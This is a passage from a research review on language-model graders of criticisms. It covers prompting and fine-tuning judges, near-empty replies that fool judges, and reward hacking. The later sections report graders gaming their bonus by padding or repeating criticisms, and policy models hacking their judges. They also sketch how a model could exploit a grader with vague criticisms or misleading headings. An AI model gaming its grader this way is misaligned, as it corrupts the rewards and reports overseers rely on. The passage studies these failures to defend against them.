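| "Where the report weighs costs against gains, it leaves out the term 'cost-benefit analysis'." | The report does not use the usual name for its method. | Does not affect the estimate | Accurate |

The consultants would mostly want the verdicts on the underlying concern, so that they know what to fix, while someone studying how carefully critics read would want the verdicts on the wording.

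The second step has the most evidence. Hong and colleagues found that demanding quotations helped at most slightly, though they tested this on essays and similar texts. Fox and colleagues' results on clinical notes also support giving the model something specific to look for.

Restating the concern without seeing the report is a proposal, and the sequence is most likely to fail at this step because every later step depends on it. In the NeurIPS pipeline, for example, rewriting a request for a baseline can drop the reason the reviewer wanted it. A person should compare a sample of restatements with the original criticisms before relying on the verdicts.

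Judging the wording separately and reporting two verdicts are also proposals, although LMCA's human raters already score correctness and strength separately. Asking a model for separate scores doesn't guarantee separate judgements. Claude Opus 4 scored correctness and strength separately when it marked the bad criticism of the Aunt Dahlia argument, and both scores were far too high. Nagl also describes a study of four US law-school exams in which asking GPT-5 to score each element of the professor's rubric did not increase its agreement with the professor. Using a new conversation for each step might make the judgements more independent, but it would require extra calls.

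A fair test of the whole sequence would compare it with a one-line prompt on the same criticisms, after recalibrating both against expert scores. The test should include both reworded criticisms and criticisms whose underlying concern has changed, so that a prompt can't score better just by accepting more criticisms.

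## Can training make a grader attend to substance?

Training changes the grader itself, whereas a prompt only gives it instructions on how to read. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fine-tuned the open model Qwen 3.6-27B on expert ratings from LMCA, which brought the model's scores closer to the experts'.

### Reading a score from ten probabilities

Models tested on LMCA normally write out their reasoning before they score a criticism. It is hard to train a grader to do this because the experts mostly gave ratings without comments, which leaves little expert reasoning to imitate. The researchers therefore had the grader skip the reasoning and answer with a single digit from 0 to 9.

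Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers take the probabilities of the ten digits, rescale them to add up to 1, and average the digits using these probabilities as weights to get an expected score. Suppose the grader gives 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8. The expected score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1. For another criticism it gives 30% to 6, 50% to 7 and 20% to 8, for an expected score of 6.9. The most likely digit is 7 for both criticisms, but the expected scores still rank the first above the second. Expected scores are also the same on every run, while scores based on written reasoning vary.

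Before any training, removing written reasoning raised Qwen's pairwise ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065, though the researchers couldn't see its probabilities and averaged eight direct answers instead.

### Why the training target is a bell curve

The researchers train the grader to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, instead of just pushing its expected score towards that rating. If only the expected score counted, a grader that put half its probability on 1 and half on 9 would get a perfect result whenever the expert's rating was 5, because its expected score is 5.

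In a simplified example, the expert's rating is 5 and the target assigns 25% to 4, 50% to 5 and 25% to 6. The training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of the negative logarithms of the grader's probabilities for each digit, weighted by the target's percentages. A lower loss is better.

| Grader's probabilities | Expected score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on 4, 50% on 5, 25% on 6 | 5.0 | 1.04 |
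| 80% on 6, the rest spread evenly over the other digits | 5.7 | 2.91 |
| 80% on 9, the rest spread evenly over the other digits | 8.0 | 3.81 |
| 45% on 1, 45% on 9, the rest divided between 4, 5 and 6 as in the target | 5.0 | 3.34 |

The first and last graders have the same expected score, but the last has a much higher loss. The bell curve also gives a near miss a lower loss than a distant one, as the two middle rows show. The researchers wanted this because the experts' ratings are uncertain, and an expert who gave a 5 might easily have given a 6. If the target were 100% on 5 instead, the two middle graders would have the same loss.

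### How much the grader improved

The researchers split the criticisms into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a grader on each split for three epochs (passes through the training data). The ranking error fell on all five splits. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8, and the trained grader often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models reasoned in writing, and the researchers averaged three attempts from each.

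Three epochs turned out to be too few, since the grader still matched even its training ratings poorly. The researchers continued to twelve epochs on one split, with these ranking errors on the test criticisms:

| Language of the criticisms | Before training | After 3 epochs | After 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

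The longer training halved the original English error, even though it used 262 criticisms instead of 343 because the researchers set some aside to monitor progress. The error on unseen criticisms kept falling, which suggests that the grader had not merely memorised its training ratings, although by the end it reproduced them almost perfectly. These results come from a single split of the data, so small differences may be noise. For instance, the untrained model did better in Mandarin than in English for no obvious reason.

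A few hundred ratings are hardly enough to teach a model philosophy. The researchers conclude that the model already had much of the ability and that training brought it out. The grader may also have learned the raters' conventions, such as giving almost no credit for merely calling a position unjustified. That would make its scores more useful without making it any better at following an argument.

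### Fewer undeserved high scores

Most of the improvement came from low-quality criticisms. On one split, the test set included 100 that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless criticisms | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

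The original model may have treated fluent, confident prose as good argument, and training may have corrected this. The gap between 29% and 10% may also reflect how Cooper and colleagues chose the model-written criticisms. They picked some because they had divided or fooled model graders, so these were more likely to fool another model, whatever their style.

Uniformly harsher grading wouldn't have reduced the ranking error. Harsher grading of machine-sounding prose alone could have reduced it, but the grader still outperformed the original model on rewritten criticisms, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from memorising phrases or stylistic habits that rewriting removes. When the criticisms were translated into Mandarin, which removed the English wording altogether, the three-epoch graders did worse than the original model on two of the five splits, although the twelve-epoch result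 suggests that they needed more training.

Neither check rules out cues that survive rewriting and translation. A grader could still favour criticisms because they are long or contain an example, without judging whether the example works.

The checks show even less about literal reading. The original model already gave a criticism and its paraphrase nearly the same score, so there was little sensitivity to wording for training to remove. An ordinary paraphrase also tends to keep the critic's mistakes. If someone rewrote the invented criticism about displaced jobs but kept the label "cost-benefit analysis", a literal grader could reject it for the same reason as before.

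To show that training helps a grader recognize sound but badly worded criticisms, the researchers would need a test set of such criticisms that experts rated as strong. LMCA may not contain many, because many of its strong criticisms were carefully written by the team. Its overall score is also lower for criticisms with errors or confusion, so a grader that learns to predict that score should learn to mark down bad wording. The product of strength and centrality might be a better training target for this purpose.

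### Rewarding agreement with human criticisms

A rating shows a grader how good a criticism is but not why. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used criticisms written by people. Their graders compare two answers, criticise them and choose the better one. Developers usually reward only the choice, but with two options a grader can easily be right for a bad reason. In one example, a person prefers the first of two answers about the French Revolution because the second contains historical errors. The grader makes the same choice but calls both answers factually correct and praises the first for its structure.

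Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare graders' criticisms with human ones. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right answer, its criticism failed to match the human one about 34% of the time, compared with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Some of the unmatched criticisms may have been sound points that the person hadn't made.

The team also labelled 49 criticisms by hand and tested how well models could tell the correct ones from the flawed ones. GPT-5 mini classified 49% correctly when it judged each criticism directly against the two answers, and 86% when it measured how well the criticism's main points matched a human criticism of the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. The sample is small, but the differences are large, and a grader of criticisms normally has to judge them directly.

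In training, the grader earns a point for the right choice and a bonus if its main points match the human's. A match requires the same meaning and the same stance, so "answer A is more detailed" matches other praise of A's detail but not praise of B's. This is a substantive comparison, and it helped somewhat. A 7-billion-parameter grader averaged 61.6% across seven benchmarks when trained without the bonus and 63.4% with it. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second average, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

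The drawback is that a grader gets no bonus for a sound criticism that the person overlooked. The method also needs many good human criticisms, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may not transfer to fully open-ended tasks. LMCA's philosophical questions are probably closer to such tasks than to the answers in this study.

The graders also learned to game the bonus. At first the bonus depended only on how many of the human's points they covered, so they listed as many criticisms as they could. The team switched to F1, which also penalises points that don't match, but in long training runs the graders began repeating the same criticism. The comparison prompt now checks for repetition first and gives a zero if it finds any.

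### Near-empty answers

A grader that accepts answers with no content can ruin a training run. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this while training a small model to answer questions, using Qwen2.5-72B to grade each answer against a reference answer. By the end, 94% of the small model's replies were just "Thought Process:", and the grader marked about 90% of all replies correct.

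The team then tested a range of graders on ten near-empty replies, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". On average, GPT-4o accepted 15% of them, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and Qwen2.5-72B 67%. All three are old models. Qwen2.5-72B had rejected nearly all the empty answers in Huang and colleagues' test, so the acceptance rate must depend heavily on the prompt and the questions.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 answers that a larger model had already marked. They added 20,000 that contained only the first sentence of a worked solution and labelled them all as incorrect. After training on both sets, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the ten test replies 0.1% of the time, though none of them had appeared in its training data.

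Most of that improvement came from the ordinary examples. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the near-empty replies, and a version trained only on the 160,000 marked answers accepted 1.1%. The extra examples mainly helped with the worst case, the combination of reply and question set with the highest acceptance rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They didn't make the grader too strict, since its agreement with people was about the same with them (Cohen's kappa of 0.90) as without them (0.91).

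Similar training examples could be built for graders of criticisms. To train a grader not to over-read, one could remove the argument from a good criticism and lower its rating to match. Giving a sound criticism a wrong label while keeping its strength score would train against literal reading. The results for near-empty answers are encouraging but don't show that this would work, because an answer consisting of a single colon is much easier to recognise than a vague criticism.

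Larger graders weren't always harder to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest near-empty replies. The acceptance rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the smallest model matches text literally and rejects anything that looks different from the reference. The largest ones may solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the reply.

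If so, the largest models were making the same mistake as the invented grader that supplied its own argument about multipliers. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the grader had nothing to solve, cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic problems. On a broader set of questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. These results give some support to hiding the target text while a grader restates the critic's concern.

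### How a model could exploit its grader

The conceptual judge's developers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge if its scores become training rewards. Reward hacking means that a model learns to raise its score without improving its work.

There is evidence against relying on a very similar design. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned graders to give a digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning, and used the expected score as the reward. These graders agreed closely with the stronger model whose ratings they had learned from, but every model trained against them eventually hacked the reward, scoring high with its own grader while its scores from the stronger one fell. Larger graders only delayed this. Models trained against graders that reasoned first scored well with both their own grader and the stronger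 one, but inspection showed that these models had learned to fool the stronger grader too.

If a grader over-reads, a model that writes criticisms could learn to say "The assumptions are questionable" about every text and leave the grader to supply the argument. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in answers to medical and science questions. They trained a small model using a grader that checked its answers against a rubric, and had three frontier models check the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the grader had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

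Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 of these undeserved credits by cause. The most common cause, at 33%, was an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. In 21%, the grader accepted an answer merely for being on the right topic, and in 18%, it inferred a claim that the answer never made. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

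If the grader reads literally, a model could use a different strategy and write criticisms that are accurate but trivial, such as the invented complaint that the jobs report never uses the term "cost-benefit analysis". Every report omits many things, so such criticisms are easy to find. A model rewarded when a grader rejects criticisms of its reports could put the heading "Sensitivity analysis" above a paragraph about the discount rate, so that a literal grader would reject the complaint that the analysis is missing.

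Mahmoud and colleagues found a related problem even with the stronger grader. On the medical questions, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers for 86% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78% when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete but much less concise, relevant and accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and little of it penalised errors or padding. A more accurate grader can't solve this problem, because it comes from what the rubric rewards.

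A literal grader's wrong rejections are probably less harmful in training than its wrong acceptances. A model that gets no reward for loosely worded criticisms may learn to word them precisely. But it may also stop raising sound points that are hard to word safely, such as claims that something is missing, which the grader could reject because of a superficially similar passage.

Several recent proposals try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a reward adds up separate criteria, a model can fail a critical one and recover the points on easier ones. Grouping criteria and giving credit only when all of them are met prevents this. A rubric for criticisms could give no credit for clarity or detail unless the criticism names a particular problem and the target text has that problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before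 training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. It also regularly compares the training grader's scores with a stronger grader's, so that developers can see when the two begin to diverge.
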